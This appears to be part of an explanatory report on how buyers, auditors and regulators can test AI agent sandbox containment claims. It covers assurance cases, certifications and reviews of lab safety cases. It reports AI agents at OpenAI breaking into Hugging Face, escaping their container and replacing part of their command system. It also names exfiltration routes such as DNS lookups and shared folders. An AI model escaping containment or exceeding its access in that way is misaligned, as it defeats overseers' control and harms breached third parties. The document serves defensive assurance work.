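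If the same proxy runs on all four platforms, a proof that it rejects unlisted names applies to each. But the vendor has to show separately for each platform that traffic cannot avoid the proxy. On Kubernetes, the standard network policy cannot force traffic inside the cluster through a common gateway, so something else has to block routes that avoid the proxy.

gVisor and microVMs help the allowlist only indirectly. An agent that takes over the host's kernel could remove the network rules, and a stronger sandbox makes that takeover harder. If the plugin doesn't enforce policies in the first place, adding gVisor will not fix it.

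A stronger sandbox may also interfere with other controls. Tigera, which sells network security for Kubernetes, wants customers to write policies once and enforce them both at a gateway and in the kernel. Tigera's *Multi-Layer Policy for Securing AI Agents* promises that "the policy you wrote is the policy that gets enforced everywhere". But Tigera also explains that only some rules can run in the kernel. Its example policy refuses requests that have passed through more than three agents. The kernel cannot determine how many agents were involved, so nothing would enforce that rule on a platform without the gateway.

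Kernel rules that depend on which program is running may not work properly with gVisor either, because the host's kernel receives calls from gVisor's Sentry instead of the agent's program. With a microVM, the calls come from the virtual machine monitor. Cowork's customers complained about the same loss of visibility, but here it could affect enforcement as well as monitoring. A vendor that tested such rules with ordinary containers should test them again with gVisor or a microVM before claiming that they work there.

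The services on the allowlist can also differ from site to site. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes from the break-in at Hugging Face that an agent that takes over a permitted service gets that service's connections too. One customer's package service may connect only to two registries, while another's can reach the whole internet. The two customers could have the same allowlist and pass the same connection tests, but a flaw in the package service would be much more dangerous for the second. GitLab recommends limiting the package service's own outbound connections and blocking functions that an agent downloading packages never needs.

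### Keeping the evidence current

In Kubernetes, an admission check examines each request before the cluster acts on it. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* rejects any sandbox that shares the host's network, requests extra privileges or does not specify gVisor. It also checks the helper containers that run before the main one, which someone might otherwise use to get around the rules. The project's automated tests submit one acceptable sandbox and 17 that each break a rule, and confirm that the policy admits only the acceptable one.

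Those tests run without a full cluster, so they show that Kubernetes rejects bad requests, not that gVisor isolates anything. The check can confirm that a request asks for a runtime called "gvisor", but the cluster's set-up determines which program that name starts. The check also applies only to new requests, so a sandbox that was already running when an administrator added a rule keeps its old settings.

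A digital signature can protect the policy file by showing who approved it and that nobody has changed it since. If a gateway accepts only signed policies, an agent cannot add a destination unless it can get the signing key or persuade someone to sign. An old policy still has a valid signature, so the gateway must also refuse outdated versions.

Attestation is signed evidence of which software or configuration a machine is running. As the machine starts, each piece of software takes a digital fingerprint of the next and records it in a security chip, where later software can't erase it. To check the machine, a customer sends it a random number, which prevents it from reusing an old answer. The chip signs that number together with the fingerprints, and the customer compares the fingerprints with the expected values. Some processors can produce similar evidence for a single virtual machine,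 so customers can check it without relying entirely on the cloud provider's word.

Attestation shows which software is present, not whether that software is secure. A host with a flawed version of runc could produce a valid attestation that it was running that version. The fingerprints are usually taken when the software is loaded, so they may not reveal later changes, such as an attacker altering the software's memory or an administrator editing a firewall rule. A fingerprint taken at the start would not include destinations that an OpenShell operator approved later. Fingerprints also cover only what the designers chose to measure. A vendor that offers attestation should therefore list what it measures and when. The customer still has to trust the chip maker.

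Tests of actual behaviour can fill some of these gaps if they run in the right place. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests that the user ask Claude to run a few commands that the sandbox should block. Commands the user types directly usually run outside the sandbox, so they wouldn't test it. Anthropic also warns users of its separate sandbox runtime that a clean start doesn't prove their settings loaded, because the runtime starts with its own defaults if the usual settings file is missing.

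Software updates can change the result even when nobody touches the settings. Claude Code has an option that stops Claude from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could override a user's choice to turn that option on. Two developers with identical files but different versions could therefore have had different containment.

Changes outside the sandbox are harder to track. Suppose one team adds a package service to a sandbox's allowlist while the service can reach only internal systems. Later, another team gives the service internet access so that it can update itself. Neither change looks alarming, but together they create a route out of the sandbox. A vendor that retested only when the sandbox changed would miss this route, because the second change was to the package service. Tests therefore have to run on a schedule as well as after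 each known change.

OpenAI came to a similar conclusion after its agents broke into Hugging Face: "It is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once." (An invariant is a property that should always hold.) It says gaps appear through human error, several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks, and changes by people who don't realise a system matters for security. It argues that organisations should have their own AI agents continuously try to break the properties they rely on, because attackers' agents may quickly find any new gap.

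OpenAI is developing tools that use its models to test its research environments regularly. The tests are meant to cover software components, supporting services and configuration, rather than just one control at a time. This would address a weakness in the old set-up, where the agents got out mainly through a supporting service. OpenAI is also adding automated probes that check whether controls work, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Its existing security teams are carrying out the first assessments, and it says the move to continuous, more autonomous testing is under way. The plan does not specify how often the tests will run or what result would make OpenAI stop its workloads. The plan is sensible, but an auditor would need the test results before counting it as evidence.

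### Settings that belong to the customer

Cloud providers divide security work between themselves and their customers, an arrangement they call "shared responsibility." A vendor's containment claim may therefore be true only if the customer has chosen the right settings.

Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE* lists settings that every sandbox must have, including gVisor, no administrator rights, and limits on processor time and memory. Google's admission check rejects sandboxes that do not comply. But none of these settings limits which websites an agent can reach, so the customer still has to supply the allowlist. Customers of the standard version of GKE also have to create a group of machines with gVisor before they can turn on Agent Sandbox.

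Responsibility for containment can shift even within one product. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, Anthropic provides the virtual machine and a proxy with a default allowlist. If a company runs the same sessions on its own infrastructure, it must handle isolation and egress control itself. Anthropic's test results for its own cloud would be very weak evidence about that company's machines. OpenAI leaves similar work to developers who run agents on their own systems. Its *Sandbox security* tells them to use isolated machines and to allow outbound traffic only to approved endpoints.

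Dividing the work this way is fair if the customer can control and check the settings. Claude Code lets company administrators require the sandbox and lock the list of permitted domains. But Anthropic says that administrators cannot lock most of the settings that loosen the sandbox, including one that runs chosen commands outside it. A company could require the sandbox on every laptop and still be unable to tell its auditor that every command Claude runs is inside it. It would also have to check developers' own settings, or put the whole program in a container or virtual machine. Even then, Anthropic calls its example development container a convention and not an enforcement boundary, because Claude Code will also run without one. The company has to use its own device management tools to prevent that.

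A vendor can reduce this dependence by preventing the product from starting when a required protection is missing. This is less convenient than a fallback, and some customers would complain, but it reveals a wrong setting immediately. For conditions the product cannot check itself, the vendor can supply a test for the customer to run on its own platform. The customer should keep the dated results, along with the policy and the software version, in case of a dispute after an escape.

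## Assurance cases and the standards behind them

An assurance case is a vendor's written, structured argument, with evidence, that a stated claim holds under stated conditions. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. A careful vendor might give a buyer a proof about its proxy, a red-team report, connection tests from several platforms and signed evidence of its settings. Without an assurance case, the buyer still has to work out whether these together support the claim that containment cannot be bypassed.

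### How a case connects a claim to its evidence

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), is the international standard for the structure and vocabulary of assurance cases. The building blocks it lists include claims, evidence, inferences and context. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the proxy refuses unlisted destinations". Evidence is something a person can inspect, such as a test log. An inference is an explanation of why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. Context defines what the words refer to, for example which version of the proxy.

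Many engineers draw their cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which dates from the 1990s, though the standard doesn't prescribe a diagram. A GSN diagram is a tree with the main claim, called a goal, in a rectangle at the top. A parallelogram below it holds the strategy, which is the reasoning that divides the goal into smaller goals. Each finished branch ends in a circle, called a solution, which points to a piece of evidence. Shapes at the side hold the context, assumptions and justifications. A small diamond under a goal means its support is unfinished.

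In the allowlist example, the goal might be "code in the sandbox cannot send data to an unlisted destination" and the strategy "argue over every route out of the sandbox". One smaller goal would be "DNS lookups cannot carry data out", with a recording of network traffic during a test as its solution. A sceptical reader should examine the strategy most closely, because the argument fails if the vendor has missed a route. A vendor that hands over only test logs has supplied solutions without the reasoning that connects them to the claim.

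A vendor's assurance case can conform to ISO/IEC 15026-2 and still be poor, because conformity is about format. The 2011 edition required a claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions, but set no requirements for their quality.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the case might be wrong. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a connection that reached an unlisted server. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a monitor that was broken during the test. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as a sound test that was run on last year's version.

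In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) made the search for defeaters an essential part of the case. They also want each step to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true as well. Most arguments in practice don't meet this standard. In one of their examples, a test has a sound judging method, a sound procedure and the right software. These three facts guarantee a sound test only if nothing else could have spoiled it, so that condition becomes a "side claim" with its own evidence. If a developer can't close such a gap, they have to acknowledge it in the case.

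Evidence must also help to distinguish the claim from its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby compare P(*e* | *c*), the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true, with P(*e* | ¬*c*), the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. One measure they describe is:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | ¬*c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | ¬*c*))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for evidence that is about equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and negative for evidence against the claim. In the earlier example of a sandbox with one working attack in a thousand, 300 random runs would all be clean 74% of the time. They would always be clean if the claim were true, so the measure is (1 − 0.74) / (1 + 0.74), or about 0.15. A red team that had a 90% chance of finding any existing route, and found none, would score about 0.82, while a month in which no agent tried to get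 out would score 0.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating such numbers in most cases, but they think even an informal comparison is useful. In their example, a program for judging test results had worked well on the previous version of a system, but the requirements had since changed slightly. They conclude that the earlier success was no evidence about the changed requirements. A vendor that reuses last year's test report has the same problem.

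Under Assurance 2.0, a case justifies its claim once its developers have dealt with every doubt they know of and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts may remain if somebody has examined and consciously accepted them.

Developers can abuse this procedure by filling a case with objections that they can easily answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes a standard record for each defeater, with the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumption behind that decision and the possible effect on the argument. A reviewer can then reopen a dismissed defeater if the assumption stops being true.

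### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

Under the Common Criteria, an independent laboratory examines a product and a national body certifies it. One requirement, ADV_ARC, is very close to the claim that containment cannot be bypassed. The developer must design the product so that nothing can bypass its security functions and those functions can protect themselves from tampering by untrusted programs. The developer must then write a description that demonstrates both.

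That description must also cover domain separation, which is how the product keeps untrusted programs in separate environments where they can't interfere with one another or with the security functions. It must also explain how the product starts up securely, since a program that runs before the protections are active could bypass them all. ADV_ARC includes Anderson's first two requirements. The lowest of the scheme's seven standard assurance levels doesn't include ADV_ARC, so a buyer can't assume that every certified product has passed it.

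Another requirement, AVA_VAN, covers the search for vulnerabilities and has five levels. At level 1, evaluators look up published flaws and test whether the product has them. They also analyse the design at level 2 and above, and the source code at level 3 and above. The product must also resist stronger attackers at higher levels, from "basic" at levels 1 and 2 to "high" at level 5.

Evaluators score the strength of an attack in points. In the 2017 edition of the evaluation manual, an attack that takes up to a month scores 4 points for time, and 6 more if it needs an expert. If the attacker otherwise needs only public information, ordinary equipment and easily available access, the total is 10, just above the "basic" range of 0 to 9. A product with such a flaw could still pass at the second level, because that level considers only weaker attackers.

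Now suppose an AI model lets a merely proficient user carry out the same attack in a day. The score falls to 3, so the product should now fail, but the certificate hasn't changed. A buyer should therefore check the date of the vulnerability analysis as well as its level.

A certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration, under assumptions listed in the vendor's security document. The United States government's earlier rating scheme had the same limit. In 1995 it gave Windows NT 3.5 a C2 rating, but only for a computer with no network connection. If a laboratory certified OpenShell 0.0.85 with automatic approval off, the certificate wouldn't apply to a customer who turned automatic approval on. It also wouldn't apply to the next update until the vendor had the change assessed. Operating systems and hypervisors often have certificates, but a certificate for the host's operating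 system doesn't cover the agent product running on it.

### The allowlist claim as a case

A short assurance case for the OpenShell statement set out earlier might have five subclaims. This is an illustration, and NVIDIA has not published a case like it.

| Subclaim | Best evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Routes:** all network traffic from the sandbox goes to the proxy | A list of routes taken from the design, and tests with a program that ignores the proxy settings and tries DNS lookups | The list omits a route, as AWS's old description of Sandbox mode omitted DNS |
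| **Decisions:** the proxy forwards traffic only to destinations in the policy or to the model provider | A proof of the decision code, and hostile tests of the code that reads requests | A flaw in the reading code makes the proxy check one destination and connect to another |
| **Tampering:** code in the sandbox cannot change the proxy, the policy or its own limits | A red team with the source code and full configuration, and dated records of kernel patches | The host has a published kernel flaw that nobody has patched |
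| **Settings:** the running system has the version and settings that the evidence covers | Attestation at start-up, and regular tests of both blocked and permitted connections | Somebody loosened a rule after the last test |
| **Completeness:** code in the sandbox can send data out only through its own network link | A review of every folder, device and service that the sandbox shares with other programs | A program on the host uploads files from a shared folder |

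If all five subclaims are true, the main claim follows. Data can leave only through the network link, everything on that link goes to the proxy, and the proxy forwards it only to permitted destinations. The agent can't change any of this, and the customer is running the system that the evidence describes.

Completeness is a side claim of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby ask for, and a vendor could easily forget it. Suppose a developer shares a project folder with the sandbox, and a backup program on the host copies that folder to the cloud. If the agent writes confidential data into a file in that folder, the backup program uploads it to a service that is not in the policy. The other four subclaims would still be true, and every packet from the sandbox would have gone through the proxy.

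The vendor could respond by removing the shared folder or by showing that no program on the host uploads or runs anything from it. It could also narrow the main claim to traffic on the sandbox's own network link. That would make the claim true again, but the developer's data would be no safer. A case should therefore record any defeater that the vendor answered by changing the wording instead of the product.

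The DNS defeater under Routes is easier to settle, by checking whether a request for a forbidden domain triggers a lookup. If it does, the subclaim is false. If it doesn't, the case should record the test, its date and the version tested, since an update might change the result. No test could remove the doubt about kernel zero-days, which the statement excludes, so this is a residual doubt that the buyer has to accept or refuse.

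Small doubts about each subclaim add up. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five, and the doubts are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Without independence, it could be as low as 75%. To guarantee at least 95% confidence in the main claim, the reviewer would need 99% confidence in each subclaim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied Assurance 2.0 to AI, repeats a warning from Bloomfield and Rushby that the absolute values of such figures have little significance. The figures are more useful for comparing two versions of a case or finding the subclaim that most needs more evidence.

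### Layers that fail together

A vendor may answer a strong defeater by pointing to another layer of defence. If each of two layers fails in 1% of attacks and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 of attacks, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both layers at once. That cause disables both layers in 0.1 × 0.01 of attacks, or 10 in 10,000. Each layer also fails separately in 0.9% of attacks, and these failures coincide in 0.009 × 0.009 of attacks, or about 0.8 in 10,000. The total is about 11 in 10,000, roughly eleven times the figure for independent layers.

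If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, and a share *β* of those failures is common to all the layers, the probability that every layer fails is approximately *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model.

| Layers | Failure rate of each | Share of failures with a common cause | All layers fail, per 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | None | 1.0 |
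| 2 | 1% | 10% | 10.8 |
| 3 | 1% | 10% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1% | 5% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 2.0 |

Halving the share of failures that have a common cause nearly halves the combined failure rate, while adding a third layer with the same common cause barely lowers it. A vendor with a limited budget may therefore do better to remove something its existing layers share than to add another layer. The 10% share is only an example, but a vendor that multiplies its layers' failure rates together should have to show why its own share is close to zero.

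Software written by different people can also fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote a program to the same specification. Across a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. So buying two layers from different suppliers doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently.

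OpenShell's private network link, Landlock and seccomp all depend on the host's kernel, so an agent that takes over the kernel can defeat all three. Shared suppliers and procedures can also be a common point of failure. A single misunderstanding with one partner left the internet connection open in all four incidents that Anthropic disclosed.

Layers can fail together even when they have nothing in common, because an attacker who has broken the first is probably skilled and therefore more likely than average to break the second. Testing each layer against ordinary agents would miss this. A better test starts the red team behind the first layer, as if that layer had failed, and measures how well the second holds up against the same team.

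### Safety cases for AI systems

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Interest in using them for the most capable AI systems has grown since 2024, when UK AISI made them part of its research agenda. Its researchers have since published sketches and templates, including one for arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. Most published arguments concern a model's abilities and behaviour, with containment as one of several safeguards.

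In October 2025, Anthropic published an early example as practice for obligations it expected to have later. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

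Google DeepMind published a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used Assurance 2.0 to look for faults in the case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months.

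The reviewers looked for examples of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both times, someone with privileged access made a change and the ordinary controls failed to stop it. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial losses. They set their own threshold because Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the assurance case.

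The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the more important claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The same gap exists between "no agent escaped in our tests" and "no agent can escape from a customer's system". The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the assurance case covered just the model or its tools and memory as well, or whether Google DeepMind had relied on it in deciding to release Gemini.

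### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that certain kinds of harm are "likely to be mitigated". The seventh, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is the side claim that the others cover everything important. Words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" make the steps inductive, so even if all eight claims are true, the conclusion is only probable.

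The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had also revised a rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, that nobody had noticed for eleven months. The earlier rating had relied on a safeguard that was partly missing, which is the kind of failure the Settings subclaim in the allowlist case is meant to catch.

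Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

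In the terms of Assurance 2.0, that last doubt is an undercutting defeater, because if Anthropic's methods would have produced a reassuring result even had the risk been high, the result is weak evidence that the risk was low. METR's reason for agreeing, the model's limited capabilities, will also get weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic would then have to rely on the safeguards that METR found less convincing.

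Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version still changed their assessment, because it contained examples missing from the public version which suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says that none of its conclusions were changed.

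METR also reviewed the same report's section on the risks of AI that automates research, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic provided extensive private data for the review. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A customer therefore can't infer from a finding of low risk that no warning was due.

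An earlier review shows more clearly that a conclusion can be right when the case for it is weak. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on automated research, which relied partly on a staff survey. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. None of these reviews tested a sandbox, so a vendor that uses Anthropic's models can't cite them as evidence for its own containment.

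### Paperwork and confirmation bias

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that destroyed it. The people who prepared the case had treated the work largely as paperwork and had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years. Vendors and buyers can make the same mistake if they assume that a sandbox is secure because it has no recorded escapes.

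Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases could fall into it. Many of those cases argue that a system is safe to deploy because its developer found no problems in testing. Aircraft engines, in contrast, are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and not simply because test planes didn't crash. The case for containment should therefore begin with the design. A vendor that writes its case a week before launch will find it hard to remove a shared kernel or to take an indispensable service off the allowlist.

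Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of OpenAI's agents, has criticised safety cases more fundamentally. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that writing them has bad "epistemic effects", meaning that it harms people's judgement, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Their reply fairly describes good practice, but it doesn't show that companies under commercial pressure will follow it.

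Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern, since the developers of a case are trying to support their own system. They consider competent outside review a good defence, but say it usually comes late. They propose that developers write countercases, which argue that the main claim is false. Barrett and colleagues did this for Google DeepMind's case, and followed Leveson's advice to begin by trying to show that the system is unsafe. They also worked separately before comparing notes, so that no one person's view would dominate.

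The review found serious problems, but it is limited evidence for the method because Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0, took part in it, and there was no comparison group of reviewers who worked without the method. Two reviewers who weighed the evidence in the way Bloomfield and Rushby suggest found the exercise valuable for their own thinking, but its outputs were "not directly useful".

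Scoring confidence numerically doesn't remove the bias either. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence scores to create an illusion of rigour, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) argues that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. A vendor that advertises "98% assurance" should show which judgements produced the figure and how far it would fall if one of them were wrong.

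*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) proposes an assurance framework based on this year's agent incidents and sets a more practical test for it. Under that test, people should revise or reject the framework if it doesn't reduce unauthorised actions and the time needed to contain them, while leaving evaluations useful. Few assurance methods include a condition for abandoning them. A company could apply the test by comparing the results of surprise escape exercises before and after adopting a framework.

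A buyer can also ask the vendor which defeater last led to a change in the product, who found it, and how the assurance case read before the change. A team that has looked hard for faults should be able to answer from its records. If the vendor can't name one, it is more likely that nobody has tried hard to prove the case wrong than that the product is unusually good.

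## What auditors and regulators can demand

A buyer who asks for an assurance case may receive a certificate instead. A certificate is some evidence that a company takes security seriously, but hardly any of the common certification schemes require an assessor to try to escape a sandbox. Regulators can make a company hand over records that no customer would see, although legislators wrote most of the relevant laws for other problems.

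### What the common certificates examine

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its own system and chooses the controls it believes meet the criteria. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether those controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

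A vendor could list "sandboxes can reach only approved destinations" as one of its controls, and the accountant could check the firewall settings of a sample of sandboxes. That would catch a missing rule, but it probably would not have caught the DNS channel in AWS's Sandbox mode, because the settings there were as AWS intended. SOC 2 doesn't require a penetration test, in which hired testers attack the system. It also lets a company leave its suppliers out of the report, so if a vendor rents its microVMs from a cloud provider, the accountant may not have examined the boundary. A buyer should ask for the full report, which describes the scope, the tests and any exceptions.

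Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a minimum level of security that a sandbox must meet. ISO/IEC 27001 certifies a company's management system, the process it uses to find its security risks and decide what to do about them. An annex lists 93 possible controls, including the segregation of networks, and the company states which ones it applies and why. The auditor then checks that the company does what it decided to do. A vendor could record the risk of a sandbox escape, formally accept it and keep its certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, takes the same approach to AI and adds assessments of how an AI system could affect people.

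FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, gets closer. Independent assessors test a service against SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One control allows connections to outside networks only through interfaces that the operator manages. At the moderate and high levels, the service must also block traffic by default. FedRAMP's guidance on penetration testing includes attacks by one customer on another and on the provider's management system, which are realistic tests of isolation in a shared cloud. But those tests don't cover an agent that sends its own customer's files to an unlisted server, so a service could pass them and still leak data.

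### NIST's reference monitor control

Control AC-25 in the same catalogue restates Anderson's three requirements almost exactly. An organisation that adopts it names an access policy and must enforce it with a reference monitor that is tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to be completely analysed and tested. Of all the requirements in these schemes, AC-25 most directly matches the claim that containment cannot be bypassed.

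NIST left AC-25, the reference monitor control, out of its low, moderate and high baselines, the standard sets of controls that FedRAMP builds on. A cloud service can therefore get FedRAMP's highest level of approval without anyone checking whether it has a reference monitor. The baselines also omit covert channel analysis, which addresses part of Lampson's confinement problem. Leaving out AC-25 is understandable, because it requires a reference monitor small enough to be fully analyzed and tested, and any system that relied on a mainstream kernel to enforce its policy would fail that requirement.

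A buyer can still write AC-25 into a contract. The contract would have to name the policy, for example "no traffic to destinations outside the allowlist", and require tests. NIST's assessment guide lets assessors choose among examining documents, interviewing staff and testing mechanisms, so "AC-25 assessed" could mean that an assessor only read a design document.

NIST is also adapting its catalogue to AI. In August 2025 it proposed overlays, which are versions of the catalogue tailored to particular uses, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents, including how to limit and monitor their access to the systems around them. An overlay can add controls that the baselines omit. If the agent overlays included AC-25, vendors selling to the US government might have to explain which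 part of their product is the reference monitor.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, emphasizes testing more than the older management standards do. It covers security, safety, reliability and other areas, and requires outside testers to attack the agent repeatedly while its certificate is valid, which suits products that change every few weeks. The tests concentrate on hostile prompts, data leaks and unsafe tool use, so they mostly show whether an attacker can get the agent to misbehave. They test the sandbox only if the misbehaving agent tries to get out. A buyer could ask the same testers to check containment by starting from a fully hijacked agent with a command line.

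### Six days at OpenAI

An outside investigator can learn things about a lab that no certificate covers, if the lab agrees. The best-documented example is the investigation by METR and Redwood Research after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 29 July, Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question and also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

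The agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could not query the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. They had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could ask for more datasets and sometimes got them. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators stated at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

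OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and they spoke at some length with nine researchers. Although safeguards were out of scope, they learned that agents had developed a way to break out of their container and replace part of the system that ran their commands. An investigator can therefore find evidence against safeguards without having permission to judge them. But showing that the rebuilt environment is sound would require the access that the agreement left out.

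The choice of data mattered as much as the amount. The first set contained about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had touched the message board. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. This convinced them that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but the dataset contained only a little over 90% of that activity because many of the transcripts were incomplete. Any auditor who depends on records selected by a company could use the same check.

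In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI with inviting respected researchers but object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". There were three investigators for more than a million message board entries. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI, and wrote that their understanding "shifted greatly" once they got the fuller dataset. If OpenAI had not invited them back after the first two days, they might have published a misleading account in good faith.

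Wijk and colleagues say the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its model for the analysis, which they value at roughly $400,000. The access was unusually good for a voluntary arrangement, but Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, has said that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite outsiders in or share data. For a buyer of containment, the narrow scope was a bigger problem than the short visit, because another month on the same seven questions would have taught the investigators more about the agents but very little about whether OpenAI's new network controls work.

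### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires these providers to test their models with adversarial methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The article doesn't mention sandboxes, so a demand about containment would most likely rest on the duty to reduce systemic risks, which covers risks that arise during development.

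A Code of Practice, published in July 2025 and signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets out one way to comply. Its security commitment is mainly about stopping people from stealing or misusing a model, but it also covers a model that copies itself out. Signatories must also look for loss of control as a systemic risk and normally have outside evaluators test their most powerful models. They must send an initial report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, has published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be.

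Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models for evaluation and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases it can also restrict a model's availability in Europe, as the AI Office's director explained in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Article 92 provides for access to the model, including its source code, but does not mention the network in which a lab tests it, so the Commission would probably have to ask about that network in writing. A provider can also be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which makes a containment claim much riskier in a reply to the Commission than on a product page.

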